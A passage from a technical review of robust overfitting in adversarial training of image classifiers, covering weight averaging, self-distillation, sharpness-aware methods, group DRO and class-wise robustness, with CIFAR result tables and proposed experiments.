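The networks' differences from $\bar{w}$ sum to zero, so averaging their outputs cancels the linear term and leaves $f(\bar{w})$ plus a small error. In a CIFAR-100 test, consecutive networks from one run gave the same label to at most 87.3% of the test images, while the weight-averaged network and the ensemble agreed on 95.3%.

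Weight averaging helps little if late training steadily moves the weights in a harmful direction. An EMA then follows the same path with a lag of about $\tau/(1-\tau)$ steps, which is 999 steps at $\tau = 0.999$. In the two-example linear model used earlier to explain Zhai and colleagues' theorem, the weighted model switches to ERM's answer for a new input at step 28. An EMA of its parameters with $\tau = 0.9$ switches nine steps later, at step 37. By step 200 both give the same output, so averaging only delays the loss of the weighting's effect.

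### Averaging and data augmentation

Rebuffi and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with TRADES for 400 epochs and lowered the learning rate two thirds of the way through. They first used the standard augmentation for CIFAR-10, which pads each image and takes a random crop. After the learning-rate drop, the averaged network also lost robust accuracy, but more slowly than the unaveraged one. They point out that an exponential moving average gradually discounts older weights. At their settings, the last third of the run lasts about 13,000 steps, and by the end the weights from before the drop make up less than 0.001% of the average.

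With CutMix augmentation, which replaces part of one image with a patch from another, robust accuracy no longer fell after the learning-rate drop, and the averaged network's robust accuracy kept rising until the end of training. The table compares test scores with and without averaging under a strong combination of attacks. All of these networks also used early stopping, so the scores come from selected checkpoints rather than the ends of runs.

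| Augmentation | Without averaging (%) | With averaging (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 49.7 | 7.5 |
| Pad and crop | 53.7 | 54.4 | 0.8 |
| CutMix | 52.5 | 57.5 | 5.0 |

(The CutMix score without averaging comes from a separate test, in which an ensemble of two networks reached 56.35%, 3.82 points above a single one.)

Rebuffi and colleagues hypothesize that weight averaging helps most when robust accuracy holds steady during training, because the average then combines only good networks. The results with Mixup support this. Without averaging, Mixup's best robust accuracy was well below that of padding and cropping, but its robust accuracy did not decline during training. With averaging, Mixup was 0.9 points ahead of padding and cropping.

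The first row of the table fits the hypothesis less well, because averaging helped most there even though a network that sees identical images in every epoch should be especially prone to overfitting. The benefit of averaging therefore does not simply shrink as overfitting gets worse. Early stopping may have selected an averaged network from before most of the damage from overfitting, in which case the gain would come mainly from cancelling noise.

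The best decay rate fits their account better. With CutMix, a longer average was always better over the range Rebuffi and colleagues tested. With padding and cropping, robust accuracy peaked at $\tau = 0.9925$, where 63% of the average comes from the latest 133 steps, or about 1.4 epochs. Longer averages included too many networks that had already lost robustness.

They also compared three snapshots from one CutMix run. The snapshots had similar robust accuracy, but of the 10,000 test images, each snapshot got an average of 888 wrong that the other two got right. Weight averaging can use such disagreement to improve accuracy, much as an ensemble does. Here, a single averaged network scored higher than an ensemble of two separately trained networks.

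Weight averaging still raised robust accuracy when extra training images had eliminated robust overfitting, so a higher score with averaging does not by itself show that averaging reduced overfitting. The curves of robust accuracy over training are better evidence, and with standard augmentation they show a slower decline when weights are averaged.

### Separating averaging from self-distillation

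Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined SWA with self-distillation, in which a network learns from the outputs of an already trained network of the same design. According to AI-SCHOLAR's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression*, their loss is a weighted sum of the usual adversarial loss and two terms that penalize differences from the outputs of two teachers, one trained under attack and one trained normally. Chen and colleagues report that the combination reduces robust overfitting and balances clean and robust accuracy better than early stopping does, but these gains can't be credited to SWA alone.

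*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) helps to separate the two because its main experiments use self-distillation without averaging. The teacher is a network that has already gone through adversarial training. If $z$ is the teacher's vector of class scores for an attacked image and $\mathbf{1}_y$ puts all the probability on the correct label, the new training target is

$$\lambda\, \mathrm{softmax}(z/T) + (1-\lambda)\, \mathbf{1}_y.$$

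A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the teacher's probabilities less extreme, and $\lambda$ sets their weight in the training target. Suppose there are two classes and the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 88%. A temperature of 2 lowers this to 73%, and averaging that with the original label's 100% gives a target of 87%.

The experiments used a ResNet-18 and attacks of 8/255. Each cell lists the best robust accuracy, then the final one.

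| Dataset | No distillation (%) | $T = 2$, $\lambda = 0.5$ (%) | Tuned $T$ and $\lambda$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.4, 41.4 | 48.8, 46.3 | 49.1, 48.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.8, 19.8 | 25.8, 23.6 | 26.4, 26.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.2, 15.4 | 17.9, 17.2 | 18.3, 18.4 |

With values that Chen and colleagues had suggested (middle column), self-distillation alone removed about 60% of the fall in robust accuracy on each dataset. With values tuned on held-out attacked images, it removed nearly all of it. Preventing robust overfitting therefore doesn't require averaging, and distillation could account for much of the combined method's success. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* reports that adding SWA improves performance further, so averaging does contribute something beyond distillation. But subtracting these percentages from Chen and colleagues' results wouldn't give averaging's share,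 because their method has a second teacher.

The two techniques also differ in that distillation changes the training targets and weight averaging does not. Distillation's softer targets reduce the label noise that attacks create by making images ambiguous. Averaging leaves that noise in place, which may be why it slows the resulting overfitting but doesn't stop it.

### Testing the flatness explanation

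If averaging works by finding flatter regions, a method that flattens the loss directly should also reduce robust overfitting. Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, provides such a test. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) describes it as a penalty on the most damaging small change to the weights. In simplified form, the objective is

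$$\min_\theta \max_{\|v\| \le \rho} \hat{R}(\theta + v),$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the adversarial training loss and $\rho$ limits the change $v$. In practice, each step moves the weights a short way up the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) does the same with an ordinary loss.

Yu and colleagues' version of weight perturbation nearly eliminated the fall in robust accuracy, which agrees with this prediction. But changing the weights in a harmful direction also makes the training data harder to fit. The method might work for that reason, as a strong weight penalty does, and flatness might be a side effect.

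*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) examined the link between flatness and robustness more broadly by measuring how much the loss under attack changes when the weights change. Flatter networks, whose loss changed less, tended to be more robust on new images, and flatness decreased during robust overfitting. These findings are correlations across methods and over time. A network that fits awkward details late in training could become both sharper and less robust without either change causing the other.

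There are also reasons to doubt flatness as a general explanation. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next changes how sharp or flat the network looks without changing any output. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues cite Dinh and colleagues' argument that no known definition of sharpness can explain generalization by itself. They also mention the Entropy-SGD method, which found wider regions than ordinary training but generalized about equally well.

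Rebuffi and colleagues' results better support the ensemble explanation, since the snapshots disagreed and combining them helped. But averaging simultaneously reduces noise, moves the weights toward the middle of a region and imitates an ensemble, so its success can't show which of these effects matters most.

Weight averaging still became a regular part of adversarial training. In 2021, combining it with CutMix brought a larger Wide ResNet to 60.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 2.9 points above the previous best result without external data. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) lists averaging and weight perturbation among the established remedies for robust overfitting. Pan's 2026 work on FGSM training still uses an EMA, although that is weak evidence about whether the strongest current defences need one.

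### Flatness and rare groups

The average loss can be flat while the loss on a rare group is sharp. Suppose a small change in the weights raises the loss on waterbirds on land by 1 and doesn't affect any other group. That group is so small that the average loss rises by only 0.012, so SAM applied to ERM would barely penalize the change. The group DRO objective would rise by 1 if waterbirds on land were already the worst group.

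*FairSAM* (2025), a study of classification on corrupted images, describes the same problem. In its account, large groups dominate SAM's choice of weight changes, so SAM's benefits can be uneven and some disadvantaged groups can lose a disproportionate amount of accuracy. The paper proposes giving every group the same total weight, regardless of size, and giving more weight within each group to the examples whose loss rises most when the model's weights change.

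*Robust Generalization against Photon-Limited Corruptions via Worst-Case Sharpness Minimization* (2023) compares SAM, group DRO and SharpDRO, which combines the two. The experiments vary the severity of image corruption, not a spurious background. On corrupted images, SAM alone did worse than group DRO. SharpDRO, which minimizes sharpness on the worst-case data, did significantly better than SAM on severely corrupted images in all three datasets, with nearly the same training time. Flattening the loss therefore seems to help on the worst-case data only when training also concentrates on that data.

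*Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) comes closer to the failure at issue here by combining sharpness-aware training with group DRO and testing the method on Waterbirds. However, it selects the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, so its scores could show that flatter solutions reach a higher peak worst-group accuracy, but not that they avoid a later collapse.

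The nearest evidence on averaging itself comes from tests on new domains, such as a switch from photographs to drawings. SWAD, a method by Cha and colleagues, adds the weights to the average at every training step instead of once per epoch. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) notes that SWAD improves accuracy on domains absent from training. The same work applies a form of SWAD to domain adaptation, where the network trains on labelled images from one domain and must classify images from another. Averaging raised mean accuracy from 59.2% to 60.4% across four pairs of domains in Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects. A method that smoothed only the classification part of the loss reached 61.6%.

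These gains are only indirect evidence about group DRO. They come from testing on domains absent from training, whereas every Waterbirds group is present in training and the network eventually memorizes the rarest one. Mean accuracy over a domain can also rise while accuracy on its rarest kind of image falls.

The ensemble argument gives a reason for caution about rare groups. Suppose three snapshots independently classify an image into one of two classes, each correctly with probability $p$. Their majority vote is right with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. If $p$ is 60%, the vote is right 65% of the time, but if $p$ is 40%, only 35%. Group DRO ended at 41.1% accuracy on the worst CelebA group. If every image in that group had the same 41.1% chance of being classified correctly, voting among three such networks would lower accuracy to about 37%. Real errors are neither independent nor equally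 likely, but combining networks that are usually wrong about an image won't generally make the answer right.

### An experiment on a collapsing run

None of these group studies averages weights during a group DRO run whose worst-group accuracy collapses. Averaging has been shown to reduce overfitting only in adversarial training, so its benefit for group DRO is an inference. Zhai and colleagues' theorem suggests that averaging would mostly delay the collapse, because if a run converges to the ERM solution, so does an EMA of its weights. Rebuffi and colleagues' robust accuracy curves with standard augmentation show a similar delay. However, Kulynych and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy fluctuate strongly between epochs, and averaging might remove some of that noise.

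A direct test would need few new training runs, because averaging a run's weights doesn't alter the run itself. One could repeat the long group DRO runs of Sagawa and colleagues on CelebA and MultiNLI, where the method lost nearly all its advantage, and save several weight averages alongside the ordinary weights. These could include EMAs covering a tenth of an epoch, one epoch and five epochs, and equal averages that start at different times. The same averages of an ERM run would provide the baseline, since averaging may help ERM too.

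Measuring worst-group accuracy throughout the run would show whether each average prevents the decline or only delays it. On CelebA, every network's batch normalization statistics would need to be recomputed on the same mix of groups, since differences in the data could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of averaging. The test set also has so few blond men that confirming small differences would take several random seeds.

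The most informative test would be to average only checkpoints from after the collapse. If this average restored worst-group accuracy, the late networks would be scattered around a good solution, and averaging itself would be a remedy. If it did as badly as the individual checkpoints, while averages that included checkpoints from before the collapse did well, averaging would be working as a gradual form of early stopping.

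## Adversarially trained networks with weak classes or groups

A single network can have both of the problems that earlier sections covered separately. Adversarial training can produce reasonable robust accuracy on average but very low robust accuracy on one class. To address this, some researchers treat classes as groups and apply a group DRO objective to attacked images. Others address robust overfitting with an adversary that both perturbs and reweights the training examples.

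### Uneven robust accuracy across classes

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks of up to 8/255. Its average robust accuracy was 43.6%, but its accuracy on attacked cat images was 17.3%. The table gives figures converted from their error rates for the two classes that were hardest and the two that were easiest in ordinary training.

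| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Clean accuracy, adversarial training (%) | Robust accuracy, adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7 | 65.2 | 17.3 |
| Dog | 90.0 | 73.1 | 33.6 |
| Ship | 96.5 | 93.6 | 59.2 |
| Car | 98.2 | 93.9 | 65.7 |

CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images in every class, so cats are not a rare group, unlike the blond men in CelebA. The ordinary network had zero robust accuracy on every class, which supports using zero as the baseline in the earlier calculation of retained gain for CIFAR-10. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) describes similar gaps across datasets, network designs and learning-rate schedules, and attributes them partly to classes that share features and are easy to confuse.

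Xu and colleagues explain the disparity with two classes whose features follow normal distributions with opposite means. One class is more spread out and therefore harder to classify. For example, suppose a single feature has means of −3 and 3, standard deviations of 1 and 2, and an attack can shift it by 1. The boundary with the lowest average error is at −0.78 for clean inputs and at −0.34, closer to the spread-out class, for attacked ones.

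| Boundary | Compact class, clean error (%) | Spread-out class, clean error (%) | Compact class, robust error (%) | Spread-out class, robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for clean inputs | 1.3 | 3.0 | 11.0 | 8.3 |
| Best for attacked inputs | 0.4 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 12.1 |

Choosing the boundary for attacked inputs lowers the average robust error from 9.7% to 8.5% but raises the robust error of the worst class from 11.0% to 12.1%. The calculation uses the full distributions instead of a training sample, so a weak class can arise without any overfitting. In the gap equation, such a class does badly on test data because its worst-case training loss is already high, and early stopping can't fix that.

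### The worst class late in training

In Rice and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 run, robust accuracy fell by 8.2 points after its peak. With ten classes of equal size, a class that starts at 17.3% can lower the average by at most 1.7 points, even if its accuracy drops to zero. Most of the decline must therefore come from classes that started with higher robust accuracy. In worst-group collapse, by contrast, the rarest group barely affects the average.

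Average robust accuracy can also hide changes in the worst class. *CFA* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which proposes class-calibrated adversarial training, found that worst-class robust accuracy swings from one checkpoint to the next. The checkpoint with the best average may therefore be a poor choice for the worst class.

Comparing studies gives a rough idea of how much the worst class loses. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 with PGD on CIFAR-10, and its robust accuracy peaked at 52.9% and ended at 45.2%. Xu and colleagues' average of 43.6% is close to that final value. In *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023) report an average of 51.4% for standard adversarial training, close to the peak, and a worst-class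 accuracy of 23.5%.

If late training explains most of the difference between Xu and colleagues' scores and those of Pethick and colleagues, the worst class lost about 6 points of robust accuracy, a quarter of its total, while the average lost about 8 points, or 15%. The studies may differ in other ways, so a single run with class-by-class curves would be much better evidence.

### Minimizing the loss of the worst class

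Applying group DRO to attacked images, with each class as a group, gives the objective

$$\min_\theta \max_k \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\, y_i = k}\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), k),$$

where $n_k$ is the number of training images in class $k$. Pethick and colleagues optimize it by sampling difficult classes more often. At each step, their algorithm draws a class, draws an image from that class, attacks the image and updates the network. It then raises the class's sampling weight according to the loss.

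Half of the sampling probability always stays uniform, so with ten classes, each class is drawn with a probability between 5% and 55%. The paper also describes a variant that draws classes uniformly and weights the gradients instead. This variant recovers Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO update, and both versions have the same expected effect on the network.

On CIFAR-10, their method raised worst-class robust accuracy from 23.5% to 32.0% and lowered average robust accuracy from 51.4% to 50.1%. Average clean accuracy rose slightly. A related method that reweights individual examples without regard to class left the worst class at 23.7%, so focusing on difficult images did not have the same effect as focusing on a difficult class.

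Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, set the class weights by the loss on held-out images. Their method uses the TRADES loss and updates the weights once per epoch:

$$w_k^{(t+1)} \propto \exp\Big(\eta \sum_{s=1}^{t} L_k^{\text{val}}(\theta_s)\Big).$$

Here $L_k^{\text{val}}(\theta_s)$ is the held-out loss on class $k$ after epoch $s$. The average loss over all classes also gets a share of the weight, as if it were an eleventh class. With $\eta = 0.1$, a class whose held-out loss is always 0.2 higher than another's has 7.4 times the other's weight after 100 epochs.

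Weighting groups by held-out loss could help against worst-group collapse. When a network memorizes a rare group, that group's training loss falls and group DRO stops giving it extra weight, even if its test loss is rising. Weights based on held-out loss would keep increasing. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for computing class weights separately from training the network, since the two may then pursue different objectives. Here the separation may help, because the held-out loss still reflects the group's poor performance after the training loss has stopped doing so. But the weights still multiply training gradients, so they have little effect once the network fits every attacked training image.

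The step size $\eta$ controls a trade-off between the average and the worst class. Li and Liu obtained these scores under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.6 | 21.7 |
| Worst-class training, $\eta = 0.01$ | 47.7 | 22.6 |
| Worst-class training, $\eta = 0.05$ | 47.1 | 28.1 |
| Worst-class training, $\eta = 0.1$ | 46.0 | 30.1 |
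| Worst-class training, $\eta = 0.5$ | 44.0 | 31.1 |

With a Wide ResNet, worst-class accuracy rose from 20.9% to 30.7%, while the average fell from 51.2% to 49.1%. Fixed weights can also help, but they are hard to choose. When Li and Liu raised the weakest class's weight from 0.05 to 0.15 (equal weighting is 0.1), its robust accuracy rose and the average hardly changed. At 0.25, both worst-class and average accuracy were lower than at 0.15.

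Li and Liu's theoretical guarantee doesn't ensure that any single checkpoint does well on every class. It bounds $\max_k \min_t L_k^{\text{val}}(\theta_t)$, which takes the best epoch separately for each class, so it can hold even if the network does well on cats only at epoch 50 and on dogs only at epoch 120. They also select a checkpoint using held-out data, so their scores don't show whether the gains last until the end of a run.

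### Perturbation limits and averages that depend on class

Xu and colleagues start from an adversarially trained network and measure its error on 300 held-out images per class. When a class's error exceeds the average by more than a set tolerance, they increase either the weight of that class or the size of its attacks (up to 16/255).

With a tolerance of 5 points, reweighting raised worst-class robust accuracy from 17.3% to 26.7% and lowered the average from 43.6% to 42.4%. Adding larger attacks raised worst-class robust accuracy to 30.5% and the average to 47.3%. Average clean accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.0%.

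An experiment on the deer class suggests why larger attacks helped. Xu and colleagues split robust error into mistakes on clean images and boundary errors, where an attack changes a correct answer. When they gave more weight to boundary errors on deer, those errors became rarer, but the network misclassified more clean images of deer. Training with larger attacks on deer reduced boundary errors without increasing clean errors.

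*CFA* adjusts both the perturbation limit and the strength of regularization for each class as training proceeds. It also changes weight averaging so that checkpoints with a weak worst class don't enter the average. Write $A_{\min}(w)$ for the worst-class robust accuracy of weights $w$ on held-out data and $a$ for the minimum acceptable level. The rule then has the form

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow \begin{cases} \tau \bar{w} + (1-\tau)\, w & \text{if } A_{\min}(w) \ge a, \\ \bar{w} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

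If worst-class accuracy fluctuates, the average includes the better checkpoints. If that accuracy falls below $a$ and stays there, the average stops changing, as if averaging had been stopped early. An ordinary EMA would keep replacing good weights with worse ones.

The same rule could apply to group DRO, with worst-group accuracy in place of worst-class accuracy. Like early stopping, though, it would be less reliable because rare groups have few held-out examples. Even when measured on 300 images, an accuracy of 25% has a standard error of 2.5 points.

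### Weak classes and overfitting

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, link uneven robustness to overfitting. They assume that adversarial perturbations create an unknown shift between classes and that the network overfits because training treats all classes equally. They also cite Sagawa and colleagues' finding that group DRO fails in large networks without strong regularization. Instead of adding a strong penalty, they limit how far the class weights can move from equality:

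$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q:\ \mathrm{KL}(u, q) \le \gamma}\ \sum_k q_k\, L_k^{\text{adv}}(\theta).$$

Here $L_k^{\text{adv}}$ is the average loss on attacked images of class $k$, $q$ contains the class weights, and $u$ gives every class equal weight. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(u, q) = \sum_k u_k \log(u_k/q_k)$, measures how far $q$ is from $u$. Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives ordinary adversarial training on balanced classes. With ten classes and Zhang and colleagues' usual value of $\gamma = 0.5$, the weight of one class can rise from 10% to at most about 57%, and no weight can reach zero.

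The algorithm recomputes the weights for every batch:

- It attacks each image in the usual way.
- For each class, it averages the difference between the network's highest probability for a wrong class and its probability for the correct one.
- It finds the allowed weights that make the weighted sum of these differences as large as possible.
- It updates the network using the cross-entropy loss with those weights.

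This doesn't require a validation set or a record of earlier losses, but the weights can be noisy because a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images contains only about 13 from each class.

Zhang and colleagues compared several methods by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. The table gives each method's best scores, with robustness measured under AutoAttack.

| Training | Average clean accuracy (%) | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy (%) |
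|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.7 | 47.4 | 12.9 |
| TRADES | 82.5 | 49.1 | 20.7 |
| Class-calibrated (*CFA*), with TRADES | 80.4 | 50.1 | 26.5 |
| Worst-class, with TRADES | 80.4 | 46.2 | 30.7 |
| Fairness-aware, with PGD | 82.2 | 49.1 | 33.7 |
| Fairness-aware, with TRADES | 81.6 | 48.5 | 33.6 |

Fairness-aware training with PGD improved both average and worst-class scores compared with plain PGD training. Some of the improvement may come from an exponential moving average (EMA), which Zhang and colleagues added from epoch 100, along with the class weights. The first learning-rate drop occurs at that epoch, and robust overfitting usually begins then. But the best scores can't show whether their method reduces the decline that follows.

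They also fine-tuned adversarially trained Wide ResNets. Two epochs raised the worst-class robust accuracy of a PGD-trained network from 24.4% to 35.7%, while the average fell from 52.5% to 50.8%. With adversarial weight perturbation as well, the average stayed at 52.5% and the worst class reached 36.9%. This fast improvement suggests that the network already had features useful for its weak classes, much as last-layer retraining suggests for rare groups. But fine-tuning updated the whole network, so the evidence is less direct. Two epochs is also about the length of Sagawa and colleagues' short group DRO runs, which avoided the later collapse.

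The improvement in worst-class accuracy doesn't establish that overfitting caused the disparity. An attack that keeps labels fixed can't change class proportions, so any shift must come from making some classes harder than others. Xu and colleagues' model produces a weak class this way without a finite training set to overfit. Comparing each class's robust accuracy on training and test images would help distinguish overfitting from unequal difficulty.

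In Zhang and colleagues' theorem, their weighted loss is an upper bound on the average test loss, except with probability $e^{-\gamma n + O(n)}$ for $n$ examples. As printed, this guarantees little, because the $O(n)$ term can be as large as $\gamma n$ and cancel it. The bound would be meaningful if that term grew more slowly than $n$.

None of these methods did well on the hardest class of CIFAR-100. TRADES had a worst-class robust accuracy of 1% and the best methods reached 3%, a difference of two images out of the 100 test images per class. Researchers are still working on these disparities. *GF-Score* (2026), which proposes a way to audit robustness by class without running attacks, lists several such studies from 2025 and 2026.

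### An adversary that moves and reweights examples

Robust overfitting can also be described as a problem of statistical error, because the training images are only a finite sample from the true distribution. Liu and colleagues account for this by giving the adversary two powers. It first moves the training examples, then changes the resulting distribution. Their uncertainty set is

$$\mathcal{U} = \big\{ Q' :\ \text{there is a } Q \text{ with } W_p(P_n, Q) \le \epsilon \text{ and } \mathrm{KL}(Q, Q') \le \gamma \big\},$$

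where $P_n$ is the training distribution and $W_p$ the Wasserstein distance. The limit $\epsilon$ controls perturbations and $\gamma$ allows for statistical error. Training minimizes the worst expected loss over $\mathcal{U}$.

*Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) presents an earlier version. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the paper's set combines KL divergence with the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which lets a small share of examples move arbitrarily far to represent corrupted data. Without corruption, the method in effect adds the KL step to standard adversarial training, so the adversary moves each example by at most $\epsilon$ and then changes the distribution.

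Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, test loss under attack is no greater than their training loss. The result holds simultaneously for all network weights if training allows perturbations slightly larger than those at test time, by some amount $\sigma$. The probability of failure is at most

$$e^{-\gamma n} \Big(\frac{4}{\delta}\Big)^{m}.$$

The radius $\delta$ depends on $\sigma$, and $m$ is the number of balls of that radius needed to cover all possible inputs. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and the default $\gamma = 0.1$, the bound is informative only if $m$ is below about 3,600.

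Liu and colleagues argue that $m$ is manageable because CIFAR-10 images vary in only about 26 effective dimensions. But halving the radius in 26 dimensions multiplies the number of balls by about 67 million, so the guarantee is unlikely to apply to their experiments.

The set in the theorem also differs from the one the algorithm uses. The KL limit in $\mathcal{U}$ lets the adversary reweight the training examples and also put up to $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the probability, or 9.5% when $\gamma = 0.1$, on inputs far from all of them. A network that fits every attacked training image could still have a high loss on those inputs. The algorithm can't include them because it only perturbs and reweights the images in each batch.

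Maximizing the weighted loss under the KL limit makes the weight of example $i$ proportional to $1/(c - \ell_i)$, where $\ell_i$ is its loss under attack and $c$ is a constant above the highest loss in the batch. If half the images share a high loss and half share a low one, the high-loss half gets 71% of the weight when $\gamma = 0.1$, however small the difference between the losses. At the same $\gamma$, no single image in a batch of 128 can get more than about 12% of the weight.

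Liu and colleagues trained networks with each method for 200 epochs, with three random seeds, and measured robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack. "Wasserstein DRO" is their method without the KL step.

| Dataset and network | Training | Best (%) | Final (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 52.9 | 45.2 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Wasserstein DRO | 53.2 | 46.6 | 6.6 |
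| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Bennouna and colleagues | 51.2 | 47.3 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Liu and colleagues | 52.0 | 48.6 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | PGD | 55.6 | 48.8 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Liu and colleagues | 53.9 | 51.3 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD | 29.4 | 21.9 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Bennouna and colleagues | 28.4 | 21.2 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Liu and colleagues | 29.0 | 23.1 | 5.9 |

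On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, adding the KL step to Wasserstein DRO reduced the fall from peak to final accuracy by 3.3 points, of which 2.0 came from higher final accuracy and the rest from a lower peak. Early stopping still did better, since the best checkpoint of plain PGD training outscored that of Liu and colleagues' method in all three comparisons. Their method also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.8% to 83.3%, and doubling $\gamma$ to 0.2 lowered it to 80.4%.

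Under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, the earlier method's robust accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 41.6% for PGD training, 42.8% for Wasserstein DRO and 44.1% for Liu and colleagues' full method. Most of the earlier method's apparent advantage therefore disappeared.

The KL step gives less weight to images with small losses and more to the hardest images. Its success agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that discarding small-loss images prevented robust overfitting, but is harder to reconcile with the idea that fitting the hardest images causes most of the overfitting.

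### Why reweighting can still help under attack

Zhai and colleagues' theorem that example weights stop mattering applies only when the training loss reaches zero, and adversarial training often ends well before that. In Kulynych and colleagues' ResNet-18 runs, robust accuracy was about 30 points higher on training images than on test images. With a final robust test accuracy of about 45%, the network would still misclassify roughly a quarter of the attacked training images. The losses on those images remain large enough for the weights to change the updates.

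A short run can also end while the weights still affect training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tune for only two epochs, and their 200-epoch comparison uses each method's best scores. Liu and colleagues do report final scores, but robust accuracy had fallen below its peak by the end of their runs. Reweighting may have delayed the decline without preventing it.

The effect of fixed weights can disappear during adversarial training, even though the attacks change as the model trains. In Li, Fang and colleagues' linear model, adversarial training on separable data converges to the maximum-margin classifier for the attacked data. The perturbations affect which classifier that is, but fixed weights don't, just as in ordinary training.

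Setting different perturbation limits for different classes can have a lasting effect in the same kind of model. Suppose the closest examples of two classes lie at −1 and 1 on a line. With equal limits, the maximum-margin boundary is at 0. If attacks can move the positive class by 0.6 and the negative class by 0.2, the boundary shifts to −0.2 and stays there, farther from the positive class. Class-specific attacks, like those of Xu and colleagues and *CFA*, could therefore keep helping after the network has fitted its training data.

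The experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues do not separate these explanations. A direct test would be to train networks wide enough to fit every attacked image, some with class weights and others with class-specific perturbation limits. If the linear theory carries over, the class weights should help less as the training loss approaches zero, while the perturbation limits should still help.
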